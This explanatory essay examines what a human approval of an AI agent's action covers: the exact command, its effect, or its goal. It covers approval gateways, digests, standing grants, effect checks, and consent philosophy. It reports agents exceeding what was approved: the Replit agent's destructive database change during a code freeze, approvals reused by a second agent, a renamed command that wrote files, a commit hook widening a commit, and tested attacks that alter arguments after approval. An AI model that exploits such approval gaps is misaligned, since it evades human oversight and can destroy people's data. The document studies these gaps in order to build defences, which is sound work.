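# What a human approval of an AI agent's action covers: the exact command, its predicted effect, or the goal

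## One approval, three possible objects

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It starts from a request in ordinary language, divides it into smaller goals, and chooses each step based on what it has observed so far. To interact with the outside world, it makes a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with stated arguments, such as reading a file, sending a message, or deleting records. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call. Before a risky operation, the harness can stop and show the call to a person, who approves or refuses it. A program that runs unattended has this approval step only if its builders write one.

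A person who presses "approve" might be agreeing to one of three things. The approval might cover only the exact call on the screen. It might cover the change that the call will make, even if a different call ends up making it. Or it might cover the goal, along with any means that serve it within stated limits. Nobody needs to choose between these readings if the harness runs the call at once and nothing has changed. If something changes between approval and execution, the harness needs a rule, called the binding, for whether the old approval covers what is about to run.

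Writers on AI agents disagree about which reading is right. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, teaches that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, and never a goal. As a warning, the slides include a secondhand account of an agent on the coding platform Replit. In July 2025, during a declared code freeze, the agent ran a destructive database change that wiped live records for about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It had a goal and working credentials, but no human saw the exact change before it ran.

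Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, measure an overstep by the gap between what a person intends to authorize and what the agent executes. They acknowledge that the agent cannot observe the intention, only the instructions, which are incomplete. In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight to Boston for under $250. One part of the system picks a ticket listed at $235, another adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, and Alice pays $263, although each step looked acceptable on its own. If she had approved an exact charge of $235, a check on the effect would have stopped the booking, but her approval was less specific.

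### A command to delete inactive accounts

Suppose an administrator wants the accounts of people who have left the company ("leavers") removed, because the company pays a licence fee for each one. The agent proposes a single command:

`accounts delete --inactive-days 90`

A dry run, which reports what a command would change without changing it, lists 42 accounts. Forty-one belong to former employees, and the other belongs to an employee on parental leave who has not logged in for more than 90 days. The list shows user names and last log-in dates, so nothing in it distinguishes this account from the others, and the administrator approves.

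The harness holds the command for a nightly maintenance window. Before then, a colleague deletes two of the leavers' accounts by hand, and three other accounts, which nobody has looked at, pass 90 days without a log-in. The same command now matches 43 accounts, 40 from the list and 3 new ones.

The command's text alone doesn't determine its effect, since the same command would have deleted 42 accounts at approval and 43 at execution. Different commands can also have the same effect. At the time of approval, a single call naming the 42 accounts, or 42 separate calls, would have done the same as the 90-day command. The goal is even less closely tied to the command. Deleting the leavers' accounts cuts the licence bill, but so does removing the licences and keeping the accounts. The same deletions would also serve goals the administrator never mentioned, such as closing unused ways into the network,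 so the effect doesn't reveal the goal.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. In the classic attack, someone swaps a file between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to agents, where the state can change between one tool call and the next. Its definition does not require an attacker and covers any outside process that alters the state, including the colleague who deletes two accounts by hand.

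To see how common such openings are, they took the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. They dropped the tasks built around prompt injection (planted instructions) and those with fewer than two tool calls, then labelled the remaining 66 by hand. In 56 of them, an earlier call read some state and a later call relied on it staying the same, though the labels don't show whether it ever changed. They also ran their agent and reported that 12 per cent of its runs contained a vulnerability before any countermeasure was applied.

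In the messaging tasks, the interval averaged 1.70 seconds, and fusing the two calls into one operation cut it to 0.07 seconds. Fusing the calls does not work for human approval, because the person has to read and decide during the interval. In the sample code from the University of Texas at Austin, an approval stays valid for fifteen minutes, about five hundred times the average interval that Lilienthal and Hong measured. The lecturer's solution is to recheck the facts the person relied on just before execution, and to prepare a new request if any of them has changed.

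An agent's call can also change when circumstances haven't. After an error, the agent may submit a different call for the same purpose or revise its remaining steps altogether, which is known as replanning. Comparing the text of the approved call with the text of the submitted one detects a changed call, but it misses cases like the accounts example, where the circumstances changed and the call stayed the same.

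### Three tests

The harness could apply each reading of the approval as a test. Let *c* be the candidate call, the one about to run, and *s* the current state of the system. Let *E(c, s)* be the set of changes that *c* would make in *s*. Let *a* be the call the person approved, *A* the set of changes they approved, *G* the goal, and *L* the limits on how the agent may pursue it.

- **Literal binding** permits *c* if and only if *c = a*.
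- **Effect binding** permits *c* if and only if *E(c, s) ⊆ A*, that is, every change about to happen lies within the approved changes.
- **Intent binding** permits *c* if and only if running *c* in *s* serves *G* and *E(c, s)* stays within *L*.

The first test does not depend on the current state *s*, so a literal binding gives the same result tonight as it did at the moment of approval, however much the accounts have changed. The other two tests do depend on *s*, so a person or a system must evaluate them again at execution.

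Each of the three is harder to check than it looks from its formula. Checking whether two calls are equal requires a standard way of writing them (a canonical form), so that a short fingerprint of the text (a digest) can stand in for the whole. Checking whether one effect falls within another requires a method of comparing them (a subsumption test). Checking whether an action "serves the goal" requires judgement.

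For the administrator, *a* is the 90-day command and *A* is the deletion of the 42 listed accounts. If *G* is a lower licence bill and *L* is the condition that the agent touches only leavers' accounts, the results for four calls the agent might submit at execution are as follows.

| Candidate call | What it would do now | Literal | Effect | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 90-day command | Delete 43 accounts: 40 listed, 3 new | permits | refuses | refuses |
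| A call naming the 40 listed accounts that remain | Delete 39 leavers' accounts and that of the employee on leave | refuses | permits | refuses |
| A call naming only the 39 leavers | Delete 39 accounts | refuses | permits | permits |
| A call taking the licences from those 39 | Delete nothing, cut the bill | refuses | refuses | permits |

No two columns match. The original command passes the literal test but fails the effect test, because three accounts are not on the approved list, and the goal test, because one account on the list does not belong to a leaver. The result in the last row also depends on how the harness recorded the approved effect, which here is a list of deletions. If it had recorded a list of licences to free, taking the licences away would also have passed the effect test.

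Any test of this kind can make a false permit, which allows something the person did not approve, or a false refusal, which blocks something the person did approve. If *P* is the set of calls, each taken in a given state, that the person approved, and *T* is the set that the test permits, then the false permits are the calls in *T* but not in *P*, and the false refusals are those in *P* but not in *T*. A harness can avoid all false permits by refusing everything, or all false refusals by permitting everything. A false refusal gives the administrator another prompt to read, whereas a false permit can delete an account and its data.

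But the three readings define *P* differently. If the administrator approved the list, the literal test makes a false permit when it allows the deletion of the three new accounts. If she approved only the removal of leavers, the effect test makes one when it allows the deletion of the account of the employee on leave. Intent binding can also fail. If the three new accounts turned out to belong to leavers, it would permit their deletion, though the administrator may have wanted to see every name first.

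### One act under several descriptions

The choice can matter even when only one event takes place. The administrator approved running the command, and in this case running the command was the same event as deleting the account of an employee on leave. It does not follow that she approved deleting that employee's account, for a reason that philosophers of action worked out in the middle of the last century.

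Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, pointed out that a single action has many descriptions, and that the person acting may know of it under some and not others. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's, though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. Her mark of an intentional action is that the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason, applies to it. The question does not apply if the person answers, "I did not know I was doing that." In the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, an online essay for students, French, Blaschko and Christy apply this test to her best-known example, a man pumping water to a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the source, and he wants the inhabitants dead. He has a reason to give if asked why he is poisoning them, but if asked why he is contracting certain muscles in his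 arm, or tapping out a rhythm with the handle, he can only say that he did not realize he was.

If asked why she had the account of someone on parental leave deleted, the administrator can give the same answer. She could not give it if she had recognized the name and pressed the button anyway. Anscombe also has a similar case, in which the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe holds that this reply does not make the poisoning intentional on her definition, but then asks whether people can settle what they intend merely by saying so. The same doubt applies to an approver who noticed the odd name and later says she only approved a clean-up.

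Anscombe also found an order among the descriptions. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to refill the water supply, and refills it to poison the household. Each later description gives the intention with which he does what the earlier one describes. The administrator's descriptions form a similar series: run the command, delete the inactive accounts, remove the leavers, cut the bill. Intent binding has to specify which of these is the goal. Taking the licences away is a permitted means if the goal is "cut the bill", but not if it is "remove the leavers' accounts". All the descriptions of the pumping are true of it, whereas "removing leavers' accounts" is false of one of the 42 deletions, so the administrator approved an act under a description that the act did not fully satisfy.

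Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives the logical form of the mistake. Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four descriptions of one action. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. If a reason were simply about the event, however described, any true description could replace any other, and his reason for alerting the prowler would, absurdly, be that he wanted to turn on the light. So a reason attaches to an action under a description. The agent must favour actions with some property and believe that this action, under this description, has it.

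Put "approved" in place of "had a reason for" and the inference about the employee's account fails at the same step.

Davidson points out that a person who turns on a light does so at a precise moment and in a particular way, but any of an indefinitely large number of actions would have satisfied their desire to turn it on. An approved goal is general in the same way, so the agent has room to choose its means, and no one can tell from the goal alone which of the possible deletions the person had in mind.

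### What a consent covers

Anscombe and Davidson write about people's reasons for their own acts, but an approver permits someone else's act. The closest philosophical work on permitting others' acts is about consent. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defines the scope of consent as the range of actions it permits, and asks what determines that range.

The public meaning of an approval should outweigh the approver's private intention in deciding what it covers. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives an example of this for consent. An owner lends a friend her summer home and says "Please, bring your dog!", picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The consent covers the Labrador even if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of what she said outweighs what she kept to herself. If an administrator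 could withdraw approval for any deletion afterwards by reporting an unspoken reservation, no harness could rely on an approval.

Dougherty's own answer is that the scope of consent depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022) quotes the principle in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An action falls within the scope if the person has consented and has not revoked the consent, and if two bodies of evidence sufficiently support the reading that the person meant the consent to apply to that action. The first is the evidence already available, and the second is the evidence the recipient would have after making the inquiries that are due. The 42 names on the screen support reading the approval as covering all 42 accounts. But the original request was about leavers, and the personnel records would show that one of the 42 is an employee on leave. If the recipient has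 a duty to check those records before a deletion, the second body of evidence counts against including that account, even though the administrator approved a list that included it.

Woodard finds the principle too demanding to guide anyone. To apply it, people must weigh convention, context, personal history and the consequences of a misunderstanding, and the two sides of a dispute will often weigh these differently. This objection is more serious for a harness than for a house guest, because a harness needs a rule that gives an answer every time.

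Ichikawa objects, more fundamentally, that Dougherty's principle merges what a person consented to with the recipient's duty to check what that was. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. On Dougherty's principle, the doctor does not yet have consent to the biopsy but may gain it by investigating how the patient usually speaks, even though the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the patient did consent, and that a doctor who goes ahead without checking is careless but acts within the consent.

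I think Ichikawa's separation is the safer one to use for agents. Suppose the administrator approves the action and goes to sleep, and the agent then looks up the three new accounts and finds that they belong to people who have left. If evidence the agent gathers helps determine what the approval covers, the agent may have widened its own permission.

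## Approving the exact command

Under literal binding, the harness compares the call a person approved with the call about to run. It has to decide which differences between them matter, and prevent one approval from running a different call or the same call twice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that does this. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and every risky call has to pass through it.

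### From a call to a single-use approval

For the administrator's command, `accounts delete --inactive-days 90`, the procedure has six steps.

1. The gateway puts the call in canonical form. The agent might write `--inactive-days 90` or `--inactive-days=90`, with one space or two, and these should all count as the same call. So the gateway parses the command and writes it out again with fixed names in a fixed order, for instance as `{"args":{"inactive_days":90},"tool":"accounts.delete"}`.
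2. It computes the digest of this record with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits. If the agent changes 90 to 91, the digest comes out completely different.
3. It attaches the name of the approver, the agent and session that made the request, an expiry time, and a random number that it uses for this request only (a nonce).
4. It stores the call and shows it to the administrator on her phone. If she approves, the phone signs the digest and the nonce with a key that the agent does not have.
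5. When the agent asks for the call to run, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy. The agent needs to send only the request's identifier.
6. If the agent sends the arguments again anyway, and their digest differs from the stored one, the gateway refuses and runs nothing.

Let *H* be the digest function and *a* the approved call. The gateway computes *h = H(canon(a))*, and the phone signs *m = H(h, id, n, r)*, where *id* identifies the request, *n* is the nonce, and *r* is the digest of a standing grant if the person gives one. The literal test *c = a* then becomes *H(canon(c)) = h*, which a machine can check in well under a second.

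An approver may also want to change the call before agreeing to it, for example from 90 days to 120. For this case, *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record with separate digests of the proposal, the edit and the result, and allows only the result to run.

Limiting an approval to a single use matters more when the command's targets can change between runs. Rerunning a call that names 42 accounts does little harm, because those accounts are already gone. Rerunning the 90-day command would delete any accounts that had passed the 90-day mark since the first run.

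Single-use approval also creates a difficulty if the connection drops just after the gateway sends the command. The approval is used up, and the gateway can't tell whether the deletion took place. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, treats such uncertain outcomes as something the executing system must handle. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system retries with a key derived from the approval record, so that the receiving service can recognize the repeat and ignore it. This works only if the service supports such keys.

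The expiry time is a compromise too. With the fifteen-minute limit in the sample code from the University of Texas at Austin, the administrator's approval would usually expire before the nightly maintenance window opened. If the approval lasted until then, the accounts could change in the hours before the command ran.

Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of attack that take place after the person has approved. The simulated agent changed the arguments, reused a spent approval, stretched an earlier grant to a new recipient, or relied on a file path that pointed somewhere new. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a session rather than a call, and none succeeded against the full design. They call this result expected, since an approval for one call simply does not fit another. They also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that in their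 model a call can run only if the person approved that same call beforehand. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the gateway's display and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person can register the signing key.
- The page that shows the call is honest.

None of this helps with the three accounts that reached the 90-day mark after the administrator approved the command, because its digest still matches at the maintenance window.

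### A precedent in payments

Banks had to tie a person's consent to a specific transaction long before AI agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments, which, according to its recitals, carry a higher risk of fraud. Under Article 5, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Changing either one invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the payment provider may accept a code only once. The regulation leaves the technical method open, as a European Banking Authority (EBA) Q&A page notes.

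Dynamic linking ties the code to the amount and the payee, not to the full text of the payment order. Under Article 5, the code stays valid if the reference line changes. These two fields are enough because they nearly determine what a payment does, whereas `--inactive-days 90` determines much less of what the deletion does.

A batch of payments is the closer parallel to the deletion. For a batch, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total amount and the specified payees. A question submitted to the EBA describes linking a single payment as relatively easy but reports market concern about batches, because one file might contain thousands of account numbers. An equivalent rule for the administrator would link her approval to the 42 names, which the command does not contain. As worded, the batch rule also seems to allow money to move between listed payees, provided the total stays the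 same.

### What "exact" has to include

Comparing the raw text of two calls can be both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because the same action can be written in several ways. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Zexun Wang, 2026) gives the example of publishing data externally, which may appear as a shell command in one runtime, a tool call in another, and a change in a hosted session in a third. Comparing digests of the raw text would make these look like three unrelated actions.

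The harness compares parsed arguments. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built turns relative file paths into absolute ones, lower-cases email addresses, and keeps a shell command as a list of arguments instead of one string. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any other. A canonical form that removes too much detail can merge calls that do different things. If a system treats `A.Smith` and `a.smith` as different accounts, a harness that lower-cased user names would give both the same digest, and an approval to delete one account would permit deleting the other.

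Comparing text is too loose because the text can stay the same while the things it refers to change. If the administrator had approved a command that reads names from `leavers.txt`, which file it read would depend on the working directory, the folder where the command runs. A command's name can also refer to different programs at different times, because the operating system looks for the program in a list of folders. In *Approval Laundering*, Yang Wang (2026) tested this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The approval covered `cat`, which normally reads files, but in the test environment the name ran a different program that also wrote to a file. The write went ahead in all 20 runs. In one run, the model declined to use its permission to read as a way to write, but the `cat` command it had already run had written to the file.

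The record should also identify the agent. Agents often hand part of a task to a second agent, and Wang found that the second agent used an approval given to the first in 18 of 19 runs. Whether this counts as an overstep depends on what the person meant to allow. Wang counts it as one because the approval didn't mention other agents, but acknowledges that this rule is a stipulation of the study and that the software's approval screen doesn't imply it.

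The design in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) goes further and commits to the effect of a call as the receiving system will interpret it. This includes the person or account the call runs under, the default settings, the version of the policy in force, and a snapshot of the system's state. Suppose the account system keeps deleted accounts for a month by default, and a colleague changes that setting to immediate erasure after the administrator has approved a deletion. The command, its arguments, the program and the folder are unchanged, but the deletion is now permanent.

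Adding a snapshot makes the digest depend on the state *s*, so the harness has to compute the digest again at execution, as it does with the effect and intent tests. If the digest covers the account list, the gateway refuses the administrator's command at the maintenance window because the list has changed, which is the right result if she approved the list. But if the digest covers the whole staff directory, the gateway also refuses when someone corrects a telephone number. Every item in the digest removes some false permits and adds some false refusals.

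### How existing software does it

Developers usually build agents with ready-made frameworks, many of which can pause a run for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes to see whether the call could change between the approval and the run. They did not count edits by the approver as a fault. A runtime passed if neither someone who could resume the paused run nor someone who could write to its stored data could change what executed. It passed in part if only the person with write access could change the call, and failed if the person resuming the run could. Two of the runtimes had more than one approval mechanism, which brought the total to twelve mechanisms. For eight of these, the researchers could measure whether the approved call was the one that ran.

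| Approval mechanism | Result | Which call runs after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The approved one; a resumed run with different arguments fails |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Exactly the code the person approved |
| Model Context Protocol, Python SDK | Pass | The one held on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | The approved one, unless someone alters the stored session |
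| LangGraph | Fail | Whatever the saved state contains on resumption |
| Agno | Fail | Whatever the saved state contains on resumption |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Whatever the supplied message history contains |
| CrewAI, tool-call hook | Fail (low severity) | The approved one, unless a later hook alters it |

The four failures have much the same cause. A person approves a paused run, and the software then looks up the arguments somewhere that other parties can write to. Storing the approved call where other parties can't change it, and running that copy, would fix this.

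The failures may have no practical effect if only a trusted service can resume a run, and Kodathala and colleagues say that careful teams can close several of the gaps themselves. A pass also doesn't establish what the person saw. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, passes because the arguments stay on the server, yet in a separate test its approval form showed the same text for two different payments. The audit leaves out three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, because they are proprietary and the researchers did not run their test procedures on them.

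Runtimes were worse at limiting an approval to one use than at binding it to the exact command. In five rows, the runtime recorded that an approval had been used only in the saved run, so restoring an earlier copy of the run made the same call execute twice. The approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own. With the 90-day command, the second execution would mean another round of deletions.

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presents as a runtime control layer for agents built with its Agent Framework, has a stricter design. Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against it and rated it the strongest design by another developer that they tested. It computes a digest of the whole action, so any changed or added argument causes a mismatch and the call does not run. It uses up the approval at execution, blocks the action if any check fails, and does not accept a language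 model's output in place of a human approval. Each entry in its log depends on the one before. The fault they found in its canonical form causes refusals, not false permits. The toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own style, so a checker in another programming language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers.

A digest only helps if the approval screen checks it. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an agent project for the TYPO3 web publishing system, reports that one approval screen compared digests to catch an outdated review, while a second screen supplied no digest. The same software could also run a destructive call after failing to record who had approved it.

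### When the exact command does more than it says

Developers can repair the weaknesses in the audit, but Wang found a limit that remains even when the comparison works perfectly. The test used Git, which records changes to files in steps called commits. The approval covered one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`. The repository held a source file and a file of rough notes, and the notes contained an edit that nobody had selected for the commit. The repository also had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before every commit, and this hook added all changed files.

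In 9 of 20 runs (45 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 66), the commit included the notes. The agent ran the approved command unchanged in eight of those runs, and in the ninth it appended a harmless status command. In ten other runs it tried a narrower commit that named only the source file, and the harness blocked it because the text did not match the approval. In the last run it did not try to commit.

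So the 45 per cent figure mainly measures how often the agent happened to use the approved wording. Every commit that the harness allowed included the notes. Under literal binding, the harness refused ten requests that named only one file and permitted the nine commits that included more than the approver had seen.

Wang then tried a stronger credential, the Approval Token. A separate process uses a secret key to compute a digest, which nobody can produce without the key, over seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the approval and the expiry time. Before each call, a guard program checks that a valid token exists for those fields. When Wang replayed the recorded calls through the guard, the number of widened commits fell from nine to eight, which is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 1). The guard stopped the run with the added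 status command because it required an exact match, while the harness's comparison had allowed extra text at the end. In a live run, the guard refused five of the agent's six shell commands and allowed the approved commit, which again included the notes.

A better digest could not have helped, because the token depends only on fields recorded with the call. The files that enter the commit, *E(a, s)*, depend on both the command *a* and the state of the repository *s*, which here included the hook. If *a* has different effects in two states, the token is still the same, so the guard must permit the command in both or refuse it in both.

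Wang points out that comparing the repository at approval with the repository at execution would not have helped either, because the hook was there before the approval and nothing had changed. In the accounts example, a check for changes would catch the three new accounts but miss the employee on parental leave, who was on the list from the start. Wang thinks the Git case needed an inspection, before approval, of what the command would do in the repository as it stood. Wang did not build or test such an inspection.

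The study is a working draft, dated September 2026 and not yet submitted to a journal. It covers one harness and one model, in environments that Wang built. The runs were not independent, because they shared a set of plug-ins and each began with a summary of an earlier session. The 45 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects. But a single run is enough to show that a command can exactly match the one approved and still have an effect that its text does not mention.

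A developer might also object that the commit did what it should. Project hooks are common, and someone who installed this one would expect it to add the changed files. Wang counts the notes as unapproved because the command's text does not mention them, but acknowledges that no real operator was asked. If the approver knows about the hook, the commit may not go beyond what they approved. The command's text is the same whether or not they know, so it can't be used to determine whether the commit exceeded the approval.

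### From one command to a class

A person who approves the same kind of command many times a day will want to approve it just once. A standing grant lets them approve a pattern of future calls, such as every command that begins with `npm run test`. The system then checks whether *c* matches the pattern instead of whether *c = a*.

The person gives the grant before any particular call exists, so the digest in Wang's token covers the text of the pattern instead of a call. This protects the pattern against tampering but does not narrow it. In all 20 runs with the `npm run test` grant, the approved test script read a file that the pattern did not mention, and the token made no difference. A grant for every command beginning with `accounts delete` would be much worse. It would cover the 90-day command, but also `accounts delete --inactive-days 1`, which could delete accounts that had been inactive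 for only one day.

The software that matches commands to approvals can widen a grant further. In the Git test, the person approved one exact command, but the harness also accepted that command with another joined to it, in effect treating the approval as a short pattern.

Standing grants can also outlast the situation they were given in. Claude Code's "always allow" rules do not record the session they came from, so they still apply in later sessions. When Wang added the session and the agent to the token, the guard blocked every use by a later session or a second agent. For the session test, Wang had to make up the earlier session's identifier, because the harness does not store one. The study did not test whether such a guard would let legitimate reuse through.

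Kodathala and colleagues limit their grants more tightly. When a person ticks "allow similar", later calls can change only an amount, up to a maximum, and free text, up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses must stay as approved. The grant applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses.

Even a grant this narrow could let the administrator's 90-day command run again, unchanged, on later nights while the session lasted. Each night it would delete whichever accounts had newly passed 90 days, so by approving the text of one command, she would have approved a range of different deletions.

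A grant also multiplies the consequences of a careless decision. Kodathala and colleagues ran trials with simulated approvers in which the agent tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. For an approver modelled as attentive but fallible, grants cut the rate at which this succeeded from 20 per cent to zero, because the gateway refused the new recipient automatically. For an approver modelled as approving 30 per cent of requests unread, grants raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because approving one grant unread also approved its later uses. These percentages follow from assumptions about how people behave. The trials also did not model a tired person's reason to choose a broad pattern.

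Payment law permits both narrow and broad classes. Under Article 14 of the regulation, a payer authenticates when setting up a series of payments with the same amount and payee, and the provider may then skip authentication for the rest of the series. Article 13 lets a payer list trusted payees and pay them without full authentication, and it sets no maximum amount. In both cases, the European Commission requires full authentication whenever the payer creates or changes the series or list.

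Bindschaedler and colleagues' system reuses earlier decisions without relying on a pattern. Before a person reviews a new case, the system looks for a past one with the same canonical form, decided under the same version of the policy by a reviewer whose credentials are still valid. If it finds one, it writes a new approval record for the current action and links it to the earlier decision. That decision must come from a person or from an automation rule that the policy allows, so a reused approval can't itself be reused. If no past case matches exactly, a person reviews the new one.

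## Approving the resulting change

To bind an approval to an effect, the harness needs a description of the change that the person can read before approving and that a machine can compare with what a command does.

### What the description has to state

The description must specify which resources may change, how each may change, and the period over which the harness counts changes. It also needs a rule for everything it leaves out.

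*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an approved outcome as a finite collection of lasting changes, each with an operation, a target and a required result. In the paper's example, the status of one invoice may go from "pending" to "paid". Repeated items count separately, so sending a notice twice does not match an approval to send it once. For the administrator, the approved outcome *A* consists of 42 deletions, one for each user name on the list.

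The EffectMatch system fixes in advance how much detail it uses to describe a change. One level records only the kind of operation, the table and the number of writes, such as "42 deletions from the accounts table". Deleting 42 other accounts would also match that description. A finer level names each resource and its new value. The harness also has to record either every write or only the net difference between the states before and after. If a command deletes an account and then restores it perfectly from a backup, the record of writes has two entries and the net difference is empty.

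A description based only on the call can be too broad to be useful. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool as pure, reading, writing or destructive, where "destructive" means nobody can undo the change. It also lists the resources each tool touches as patterns over the tool's arguments, with a wildcard for any argument not yet known. The 90-day command contains no user names, so its description would be "destructive, any account", and an administrator who approved it would be approving the deletion of every account in the company.

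Such labels can also become false. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks calls against what each tool declares about itself, gives the example of a tool whose calls still pass after the service behind it starts writing records, because the tool keeps its read-only label.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records for coding agents' commands with traces of what ran. They sorted the commands' effects into six classes, such as running a process, changing a file or using the network, and found that 40 records omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced the number to 17, and also adding the project's own configuration files reduced it to 13. In one case, the record for a package installation mentioned only a process, but the installation also ran a script from the project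 and wrote a file. The researchers built many of the 111 cases, including all 13 that remained, to exercise such mechanisms, so the counts don't measure how often records omit effects in ordinary work.

The definition also sets the period. It covers effects from the start of the permitted call until the work that call started finishes, becomes idle, or reaches another request that needs its own approval. This includes anything a run did before it failed. If the account system erases deleted accounts only after a month, the erasure falls outside this period, so the harness will check it only if the description mentions it.

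EffectMatch can observe only the tables and other objects inside its boundary. An unlisted change inside the boundary leads to a refusal, but nobody checks changes outside it. If the boundary included accounts but not the documents their owners had shared, an account deletion that also removed those documents would look correct. To reduce this risk, the database version refuses to start a call if it finds a way for the call to cause a lasting change that EffectMatch can neither observe nor block.

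### Three ways to compare changes

Let *A* again be the approved changes, and let *E* be the changes that the candidate call would make now. The harness could use any of these tests:

- **Identical effect** permits the call if and only if *E = A*.
- **Subsumption** permits it if and only if *E ⊆ A*.
- **Required end state** permits it if and only if the state after the call satisfies a condition *Q*.

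For the administrator, *Q* might be that none of the 42 accounts exists and that the call left every other account in place. Without the second condition, the 90-day command would satisfy *Q* even though it deletes 43 accounts.

| Situation at execution | Identical effect | Subsumption | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed; the command would delete the 42 | permits | permits | permits |
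| Two of the 42 are already gone; it would delete 40 | refuses | permits | permits |
| Two are gone and three are newly inactive; it would delete 43 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Two are gone; the agent submits a call naming only 10 of the other 40 | refuses | permits | refuses |

The refusal in the second row is hard to defend. The administrator wanted 42 accounts removed, a colleague has already removed two of them, and the command would remove the rest.

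The last row shows a weakness of subsumption, which limits the changes a call may make but doesn't require it to make all of them. This is harmless with deletions alone, since the agent can delete the other 30 accounts later. It is dangerous when one approved change must not happen without another. If the administrator had approved exporting each leaver's mailbox and then deleting the account, a call that deleted the accounts without exporting anything would pass, because its changes are a subset of the approved ones. A harness that uses subsumption should treat each mailbox export and the matching account deletion as a single item.

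EffectMatch tests for an identical effect, so it catches omissions. Its developers took 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, worked out the correct result of each in advance, and then introduced faults: a missing write, a repeated write, an altered value or an extra change. EffectMatch committed all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 wrong results. Missing writes caused 36 of the wrong results, and a subset test would probably have accepted most of those. EffectMatch also committed 27 runs in which a repeated write did not change the final state. A simpler safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, blocked 12 of those 27 runs and accepted all 117 wrong results.

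These tests show that the comparison works when someone supplies a correct and complete *A*. The researchers wrote each *A* by hand from the task descriptions. EffectMatch ties each approval to a version of the relevant state, so the administrator's approval would lapse when that state changed, and she would get a new request.

None of the three tests protects the employee on parental leave, whose account was on the approved list, because a comparison with *A* can't reveal a mistake in *A*. The administrator might have noticed the mistake if the description had shown each person's employment status, though people may not read such descriptions carefully.

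### Checking again before the call runs

To apply the subset test before a call runs, the harness must determine what the call would do now. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents EffectGuard, a program that does this with a dry run. When the agent proposes a risky call, EffectGuard works out the concrete changes it would make, and the person approves those changes. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard checks whether the changes the call would now make are still within the approved ones.

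The paper uses the term "stale consent" for the underlying failure, in which the approved call runs but its effect has changed since approval. This can happen when a mailing list has gained members or a pointer such as "latest report" now leads to a different file.

The researchers tested EffectGuard by having language models propose calls in four simulated domains, with four tool interface designs. Stale consent could arise much more often with dynamic handles than with concrete execution. The 90-day condition works like a dynamic handle because it stands for whatever it matches when the call runs. A call listing the 42 names is concrete.

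Across 1,377 valid proposals, approvals tied to the tool, to the session or to the arguments led to unsafe, broadened effects in 7.8 per cent of cases, or about 107 proposals. EffectGuard committed none of these. The researchers also tried two alternatives:

- **Snapshot locking** cancels the approval if the recorded state changes. It prevented every unsafe commit but also blocked harmless calls, as it would if the colleague had only deleted two of the listed accounts. EffectGuard blocked no harmless calls.
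- **Resolved-argument approval** has the person approve the concrete targets, such as the 42 names. It could handle only 49.0 per cent of cases, and still let unsafe effects through when a pointer or a default value had changed.

The 7.8 per cent depends on how often the simulations changed the state after approval, so it can't be applied to ordinary use. EffectGuard's two zeros largely reflect its design, because it checks whether an effect goes beyond the approved one, and the experiment uses the same test to count an effect as broadened. The zeros mainly show that EffectGuard worked out the effects correctly in these domains. I find it more informative that an approval tied to the exact arguments did no better than one for the whole session. This happened because the arguments stayed the same while their meaning changed.

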